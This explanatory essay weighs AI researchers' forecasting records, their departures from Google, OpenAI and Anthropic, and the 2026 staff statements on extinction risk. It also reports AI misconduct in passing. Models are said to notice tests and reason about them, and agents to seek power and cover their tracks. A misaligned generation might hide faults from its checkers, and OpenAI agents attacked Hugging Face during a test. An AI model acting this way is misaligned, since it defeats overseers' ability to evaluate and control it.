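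In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of computer code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. Human programmers were still writing much of the world's code that September, so on the obvious reading he was wrong. In October he said that the 90% had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, a much smaller claim than the one most people had heard. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, as Todd found company leaders often are.

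The best-known sceptical predictions underestimated AI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. About a year later, GPT-4 could easily answer such questions. LeCun's broader claim, that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, is still open, and he can point out that current models learn from images as well as text. But he was wrong about what a neural network can learn, which is his own subject.

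In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus suggested that the method might already be close to diminishing returns. AI systems have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so any limit was further off than he thought. He was right that reliability would remain a problem, as chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. He also recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules, which chatbots arguably do when they run a calculator or a proof checker. Marcus now writes that machines will "presumably" become superintelligent eventually, so his remaining disagreement with researchers who fear extinction is mostly about when that will happen and whether it would kill us.

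### What a record can test

A single prediction is weak evidence of a researcher's forecasting skill. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a researcher is a good forecaster, who gets 80% of such questions right, or is only guessing and gets 50% right. One correct answer favours "good forecaster" by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5), and it takes five in a row to reach about 10 to 1. One wrong answer favours guessing by 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2). Goldman adds that a correct answer is more impressive when many answers were possible, as when engineers found a series of steps that landed a spacecraft on the moon.

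These four predictions are also not a fair sample. People remember them because they were bold and at least partly wrong, and tend to forget dull forecasts that came true. Such lists rarely include a major success that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share, their early support for neural networks. That success is a good reason to take all three seriously about where the technology is going, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

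With those cautions, the wrong predictions form a pattern. Hinton and Amodei expected change too soon, while LeCun and Marcus named limits that AI soon passed. Similarly, most forecasting panels underestimated what AI would be able to do but were right to expect little change so far in jobs and growth. An outsider might reasonably lean towards the worried camp on what AI will be able to do, and towards the sceptics on how quickly the world will change as a result.

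Neither habit is strong evidence of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. A researcher's record helps when the new question resembles the old ones, but having been right about code or CT scans doesn't make a researcher much more likely to be right about this. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, the answer also won't become easy to check with time.

Dated predictions about the steps in between are the better tests. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has more recently said it may also change and expand some kinds of work. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects the losses within 18 months, according to Angelo's article of May 2026. LeCun sees AI as no different in kind from earlier technological revolutions. Official employment figures should show who was wrong well before anyone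 can settle the argument about extinction.

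## Researchers who left Google and OpenAI, 2020 to 2025

Several of the researchers who left Google and OpenAI between 2020 and 2025 with a public statement objected to how their employer behaved. Three of the best-known critics from Google think talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Hinton, whose exit got the most attention, says he mainly wanted to retire. Most of the researchers who made statements didn't claim that they had seen something terrifying inside the company and now expected everyone to die.

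### Hinton's retirement

Hinton joined Google for the money. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that he has a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to be sure the son would never end up on the street, more than he could earn as an academic. So at 65 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, set up a small company around their image-recognition work and auctioned it. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that Google paid $44 million. Hinton worked there half-time for ten years, rising to vice president and engineering fellow.

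Hinton gave notice in April 2023, and the New York Times published Metz's interview with him on 1 May. He hadn't signed either of that spring's two open letters about AI, one of which called for a six-month pause in development. He told Metz that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Fortune (2023) reported that he also said he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, which sounds like a criticism of what it did next.

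The same day, in a Twitter post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), Hinton complained that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about Google, and that they would be more credible if he didn't work there.

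In the same interview, covered in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He thus gave his age as a reason when he quit, and he has since given it more weight. In June 2024 he told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. A year later he called retirement the main reason, adding that he was making more mistakes when he programmed. He had chosen the exact date so that he could speak freely at an MIT Technology Review conference. In July 2025 he said the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, but that "it's a myth", according to Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* (2025).

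Geoffrey Hinton's explanations for leaving Google mostly fit together. He wanted to retire, and he picked a date that suited his warning. His statements about his freedom at Google are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that he couldn't do so while Google paid him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*. In 2025 he said Google had encouraged him to stay and do whatever he liked on AI safety. He explains that "you kind of censor yourself" at a big company because it feels wrong to damage your employer, even if you could get away with it.

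That is believable, and it's a reason to wonder what current employees leave out. But it also means that nobody silenced Hinton, and he doesn't claim to have discovered a secret at Google that explains his alarm. An outsider should judge his warning on the arguments he gives in public, to which his resignation adds little.

Hinton didn't ask the industry to stop. In 2023 he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said he wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). Since then he has made warning people his main mission, and Ma reported that he addressed an AI briefing for US senators in September 2026. His estimates of the risk have remained inconsistent. The headline of an October 2026 interview quotes him giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us" (Alpañés, 2026, *Geoffrey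 Hinton, the godfather of AI*), a month after he told the BBC that 1% would be silly.

### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton admits that he was slow to recognise that AI might become smarter than humans. He said in the 2025 podcast that other people had seen this 20 years earlier, but that neural networks were then so bad at vision and language that worrying about it seemed silly. He told the Times that he had expected smarter-than-human AI to be 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. He changed his mind during what he calls "a eureka month or two", around the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

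Part of the reason was that a Google model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which Hinton had always regarded as a sign of real understanding. The rest came from his attempt to save electricity by running language models on analogue hardware. This hardware does arithmetic with continuously varying electrical signals and could need much less power than digital chips, but no two analogue devices are exactly alike, so what one has learned can't simply be copied to another.

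Digital chips don't have this problem. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, let each copy learn from different material, and combine what they learned. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

Humans share knowledge through sentences, and listeners learn from them as the connections in their brains change. In Hinton's example, hearing "fish and chips" teaches you hardly anything, while "fish and cucumber" makes you wonder why the speaker said cucumber. Computers can copy a model with a trillion connections, each stored as a 16-bit number, in minutes. Passing on those 16 trillion bits at the speed of speech, about 40 bits a second, would take nearly 13,000 years.

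Hinton also thought digital systems might be better learners than people. The human brain has 100 trillion connections, and he put the number in the technology behind ChatGPT at half a trillion to a trillion, but he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that Hinton suspected GPT-4 had a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

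This comparison is weaker than the one about copying. A brain also uses its connections to walk, see and recognise faces. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas a large language model trains on trillions, so the brain still seems to learn more from each word. Hinton replies that a trained model can pick up new things very quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new result faster than a schoolchild would.

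Events since 2023 have mostly supported Hinton's view of how capable AI would become. But we can't infer what an AI system would do with its knowledge from how fast that knowledge can be copied. To argue that point, Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, which he brought up at the MIT Technology Review conference, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. LeCun could accept everything Hinton says about digital learning and still expect engineers to build obedient machines.

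Hinton's new view of timing has been fairly stable. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he guessed that there was a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than humans in five to 20 years. He then remembered that he had made the same guess a year earlier, and changed it to four to 19 years.

### The researchers Google forced out

More than two years before Hinton retired, Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team. One of them, Timnit Gebru, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. The title compares such a model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

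Gebru and her colleagues warned that models trained on internet text absorb the prejudices in it. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes an experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When researchers typed "the white man worked as", it continued with jobs such as police officer, judge and president of the United States. For "the Black man worked as", it wrote "a pimp for 15 years". Companies tried to filter the training text, but filtering could also remove slurs that gay people had reclaimed.

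Gebru says the paper had passed Google's normal approval process before the company told her in November 2020 to remove its employees' names. She offered to remove hers if Google told her who had criticised the paper and made future reviews more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She also emailed a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned that she no longer worked at Google.

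Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, said the paper raised valid concerns but left out too much relevant research. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company handled her exit.

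Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, in February 2021, as The Verge reported. The company accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems. She had been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Gebru later founded an independent research institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face.

Neither of them was warning about extinction, and both object when others make it the main subject. In May 2023, Gebru called such talk "extremely distracting" because it draws attention from harms that people could deal with now (Pringle, 2023). She stresses that companies choose what they build and profit from it, so she doesn't want them to blame a machine as if it had a will of its own.

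Some of those harms are serious. Rolling Stone India reports that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match by facial-recognition software. They held her for 11 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

### Whittaker's criticism and Hinton's answer

Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019, after organising employees against a contract to build image-analysis software for military drones. She says Google pushed her out, but the company says she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who hadn't supported Gebru, Mitchell and others when they took real risks much earlier in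 their careers. Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was also upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google.

When a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru, he said her group's concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, according to West Hawaii Today (2023). He also said that it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first. Whittaker replied that speaking out after leaving is easier for the individual, but that employees who stay and refuse work as a group have much more power. She also argued that today's harms are existential for the people who suffer them, and that Hinton could ignore them because they didn't threaten him.

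Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and chose not to comment on her exit because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his view that an intelligence that replaces humans is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he said those "need to be confronted urgently".

Whittaker's personal criticism of Hinton seems only partly fair to me. His public support would have helped Gebru a great deal, but not knowing whom to believe is a respectable reason to stay quiet. Either way, his silence in 2020 has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

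Her argument against the danger itself is weaker. She sees no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness" and says people can still unplug the servers. The extinction argument doesn't require consciousness, since a chess program can win without having any experiences. Unplugging the servers works only if people notice the problem in time and agree to act.

In the Nobel interview, Hinton gave a better reason for worrying less about bias. Engineers can freeze a model and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. He thinks the aim should be systems that are much less biased than whatever they replace. Gebru could answer that a company has to want to measure bias, and that her experience at Google wasn't encouraging.

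Hinton and Gebru also disagree about what language models are. Hinton told the Edinburgh interviewers that he concentrated on the existential threat partly because many people dismissed the models as "just stochastic parrots" that understood nothing. The models have since proved major mathematical theorems, which makes that description hard to defend. But Gebru's evidence about bias doesn't depend on the parrot comparison, because a model can excel at mathematics and still treat job applicants unfairly.

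### The people who left OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, one of the students who sold a company to Google with Hinton, co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In November 2023, he and other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Several of the best-known departures came over the following year, but an important group had already left OpenAI at the end of 2020.

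| Who | Role at OpenAI | Left | Main point on leaving | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Wanted to pursue a different vision | Co-founded Anthropic |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher | February 2024 | Lost trust in OpenAI's decisions | Public advocacy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Founded a forecasting non-profit |
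| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher | April 2024 (dismissed) | Criticised OpenAI's security | Started an investment fund |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | Expressed confidence in OpenAI | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Nobody is ready for AGI | Founded a non-profit that promotes AI audits |
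| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | November 2024 | Frightened by the pace of AI development | Independent writing |

Amodei left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's announcement said that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, though Anthropic now sells AI products. Amodei has denied the common claim that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own. Safety was a large part of that vision, but the founders didn't publicly predict extinction when they left. Christiano left soon afterwards and started a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR.

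Leike and Sutskever ran the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In a series of posts on X in 2024, Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team.

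Leike also called building smarter-than-human machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor", so he thought the stakes were high. But his complaint was about how OpenAI divided its attention and resources, which he had seen for himself, and even someone who thinks extinction is impossible could agree with it.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also complained mainly that they no longer trusted OpenAI. Saunders said he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", and in September 2024 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He warned the senators about autonomous cyberattacks and new biological weapons, which could be catastrophic without killing everyone. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time AGI arrives. Unlike most of the others, he has also given a very high probability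 of doom, 70%. His non-profit published the "AI 2027" scenario.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He says the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also says he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI disputes his account. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He takes the danger of losing control seriously, but he wants America to build superintelligence first, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants.

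Brundage was friendlier toward OpenAI when he left. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI "nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. A person can believe the world is unprepared for AGI without expecting it to kill them.

Adler came closest to a statement about extinction. When he announced his exit in January 2025, he said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family or retire. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said no company had solved alignment. He gave no probability, and his fears were about the whole industry rather than anything he reported finding at OpenAI.

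Sutskever, the most senior person to leave in 2024, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he co-founded a company solely to build a safe superintelligence. He may have expressed confidence in OpenAI out of politeness, but an outsider can't count his exit as a warning based on a guess about what he really thought.

### Complaints about conduct, and the jobs people took next

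Complaints about a company's conduct can still matter to an estimate of extinction risk. Christiano thought an AI takeover was much more likely if nobody tried to prevent it. Anyone who agrees has reason to worry more if a leading company like OpenAI neglects safety. Someone like LeCun, who thinks these systems can't become superintelligent, would conclude only that the company is badly run.

Outsiders can also check some of these complaints. For example, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

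The departing researchers' next jobs are also evidence of what they believe. Amodei, Leike and Sutskever all went on to companies trying to build very powerful AI, and Aschenbrenner's fund invests in businesses that should profit from it. Unless they are behaving very strangely, none of them can think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone no matter who built it. Their choices make more sense if they believe that somebody will build it anyway and that a more careful developer would make a good outcome more likely. Gebru and Whittaker would probably say that this belief serves the interests of people who found AI companies.

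Researchers who left the industry for research, advocacy or writing also disagree with each other. Kokotajlo wants people to prepare for superintelligence arriving within years, while Gebru's institute studies the harm that existing systems do to workers and minorities. Whittaker helped run a university research institute on AI's social effects before she moved to Signal. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto but hasn't gone back to ordinary academic work. In 2025 he told a podcast host that, unlike people still working in the industry, he can say what he likes because he is old and unemployed.

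## The resignations and staff statements of 2026

Hinton could speak freely because he had retired. Most of the insiders who spoke about extinction in September 2026 still worked for the companies they were talking about, and were responding to a colleague who had just quit. A resignation at the start of the year had been much vaguer.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February in a letter posted on X, which included four footnotes and a poem. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Gizmodo reported that a footnote mentioned the term "poly-crisis" and cited a book about CosmoErotic Humanism.

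Sharma doesn't belong in a count of researchers who quit because they expect AI to kill everyone. He gave no probability of extinction and didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular unsafe decision. He came closest when he said how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at Anthropic constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. But he had noticed the same thing in himself and in society at large. He planned to move back to Britain and take a degree in poetry.

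Other departures that winter had even less to do with extinction. PC Gamer lists three more technical staff who had recently left Anthropic, all apparently for other work in or near the AI industry. An OpenAI researcher resigned in the same week as Sharma over the company's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT, according to a news story reposted on libretechni.ca.

### The July letter

The next big statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of the frontier companies who weren't leaving. They published it on 28 July, days after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. News reports give different totals because people kept signing, and Willison later counted 1,324.

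The signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They therefore wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

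The letter doesn't mention extinction. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was deliberate, so that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The signatories' comments support this, since their views differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another OpenAI employee opposes stopping and looks forward to living alongside a pantheon of superintelligences. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

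Nate Soares complained that the letter was still too soft. It opens by saying that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed", which he considered a strange way to describe experts disagreeing about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He has a point, since someone who read only the letter wouldn't learn that some signatories fear everyone will die. But fewer people would surely have signed a blunter letter.

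Critics from the other side doubted the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a fair criticism of Amodei, who signed as Anthropic's chief executive, but not of an engineer with no say over the schedule. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Others suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Meta's chief scientist signed, and on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

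Few of the companies' employees signed. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories from each company on the first evening with the number of people who list that company as their employer on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces the results.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

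These are lower limits on support. Some people hadn't heard about the letter yet, and others may have agreed with it but preferred not to sign publicly. LinkedIn's headcounts also include lawyers and sales staff, so the share among researchers is probably higher. But Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so signing was fairly safe there.

### Coxon's argument

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after only four months. He explained why in a seven-part thread on X, timed to coincide with an interview in the Wall Street Journal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. As Gizmodo notes, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

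Coxon expects that AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He told CNN that he fears the use of AI to make itself more intelligent, rather than today's models, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He also told the Journal that the faster timelines were plausible, and on those timelines things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

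He then accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards such systems without acting responsibly. His account of Anthropic is mostly a prediction rather than a report of misconduct. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it to because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The one problem he reported from his daily work was that models detect when somebody is testing them and reason about it. Anthropic lists the same problem among the ways its own risk rating could be wrong.

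Coxon gives different reasons why insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic carry on. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes very well, but believe that no rival would be as responsible and that the best hope is therefore for Anthropic to get there first.

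That belief is plausible, and an example with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose a superintelligence from Anthropic would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and one from a rival 20%. If Anthropic stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17% (⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%). But another strong competitor also makes everybody hurry. If the extra haste raised both risks by a quarter, to 12.5% and 25%, the total would be about 21%, slightly higher than if Anthropic had stayed out. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people at Anthropic can sincerely disagree about whether they should be there.

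Finally, Coxon argued that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, not fake. His argument against companies deciding alone is the least controversial step, because it doesn't require a high probability of extinction. Most people wouldn't let a company decide for itself whether to run a 1% risk of killing its neighbours. A sceptic can still reject the argument by putting the risk close to zero, as LeCun does.

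Coxon left the industry altogether. He asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway", or take the chance to "call for different conditions". Forlini complained that Coxon never told the public what to do.

### The colleagues who replied

Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", perhaps by the end of the decade. The replies from staff mattered more than the thread, because one person can easily be wrong about what thousands of others think.

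Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes later, judging by the timestamps on the posts Zeteo reproduces. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying hard but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on course to find one. His estimate covers systems that don't exist yet, so it is compatible with Anthropic's low rating for its July models. The Next Web stresses that the estimate was personal and not a company forecast. Anthropic had not published a corporate response to the resignation when that article appeared.

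Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. This claim is broader than Hubinger's, since "similarly bad outcomes" could include disempowerment. Marks wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

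Marks also described the plan for superintelligence, "insofar as there is a plan". Current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them. The hope is that each generation will be good enough at alignment to train the next one better than humans could. But this has to work several times in a row. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, ten of them would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% each, the figure would be about 90%. These estimates are too low if later generations can repair the faults of earlier ones, and too high if a badly aligned generation hides its faults from the people checking it.

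Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said that such worries were common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet, and that his day job had been to think about how to stop it.

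Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious. He didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction", but he could see several ways for AI to go badly and found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Zeteo considerably overstated his view by counting him, in its headline, among nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon".

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In the same week, by contrast, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's own board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

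According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

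He gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once that happens, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second is that companies train agents by rewarding them for results and letting them get as much reward as they can. In theory, such an agent could learn to seek power and cover its tracks whenever that would earn more reward. Christiano said the recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

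He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken literally, those figures mean that the danger is growing. The chance of getting through safely falls from 96% after one year to 85% after three, which works out to a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, compared with 4% in the first.

In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would ever take over, and 22% for any AI takeover, with no fixed date. He now gives 15% for the next three years alone. The events may not be quite the same, and he warns again that these are subjective beliefs which he doesn't expect to be precise or stable. Even so, it's hard to read the new figures as anything but a large increase in his estimate of near-term risk.

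Christiano described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Some readers were dismayed anyway, and one resigned from a research community in which Christiano is influential. Another reader quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release. That is substantial power on paper, but an obvious problem raised in the same discussion is that much of the danger comes before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test.

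Hinton also agreed on *Newsnight* that week that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. The figure came from Hubinger's reply, although some coverage attributed it to Coxon. Hinton had been giving estimates of 10 to 20% for years, so his agreement adds little new evidence.

### The political response

Politicians reacted much faster than they had to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), by 12 September three US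 senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same bill.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the heads of frontier companies also called for a slowdown in the days after the thread. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written just before the thread that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. But Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies had paused some of their work after the summer's break-ins, so the calls weren't entirely empty, but the leaders were still asking for somebody to slow everyone down together, as the July letter had.

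On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Coxon, Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, were due to testify, along with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. ABC News (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the industry insiders called for greater oversight.

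The council's speaker, Julie Menin, gave whistleblowers too much credit when she said they were the reason the world had learned of AI's potential dangers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, while running the companies concerned, but Coxon got people to notice the dangers.

### Why this post and not the others

Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. One person can view the same post several times, but a difference that large still needs explaining, especially since Coxon was less senior than Leike and much less famous than Hinton.

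Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public was already angry with the AI industry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone had an opinion about them. Public opinion turned against them in polls in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

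This is plausible, but a high electricity bill gives people a reason to enjoy hearing an insider call AI companies irresponsible, not a reason to believe in extinction. The timing also fits less well than it seems to, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and his letter spread far less widely. But Sharma blamed the state of the whole world and left to study poetry, while Coxon named two companies and said they were gambling with people's lives. Coxon also had a newspaper interview ready, came forward after a summer of AI break-ins, and drew a reply from Hubinger that itself got 40 million views.

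The other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they keep coming across it, so they repeat it, and others then see it more often. Chance can decide which post starts the process. An early share by a popular account may be enough, and a nearly identical post a year earlier may not have had one.

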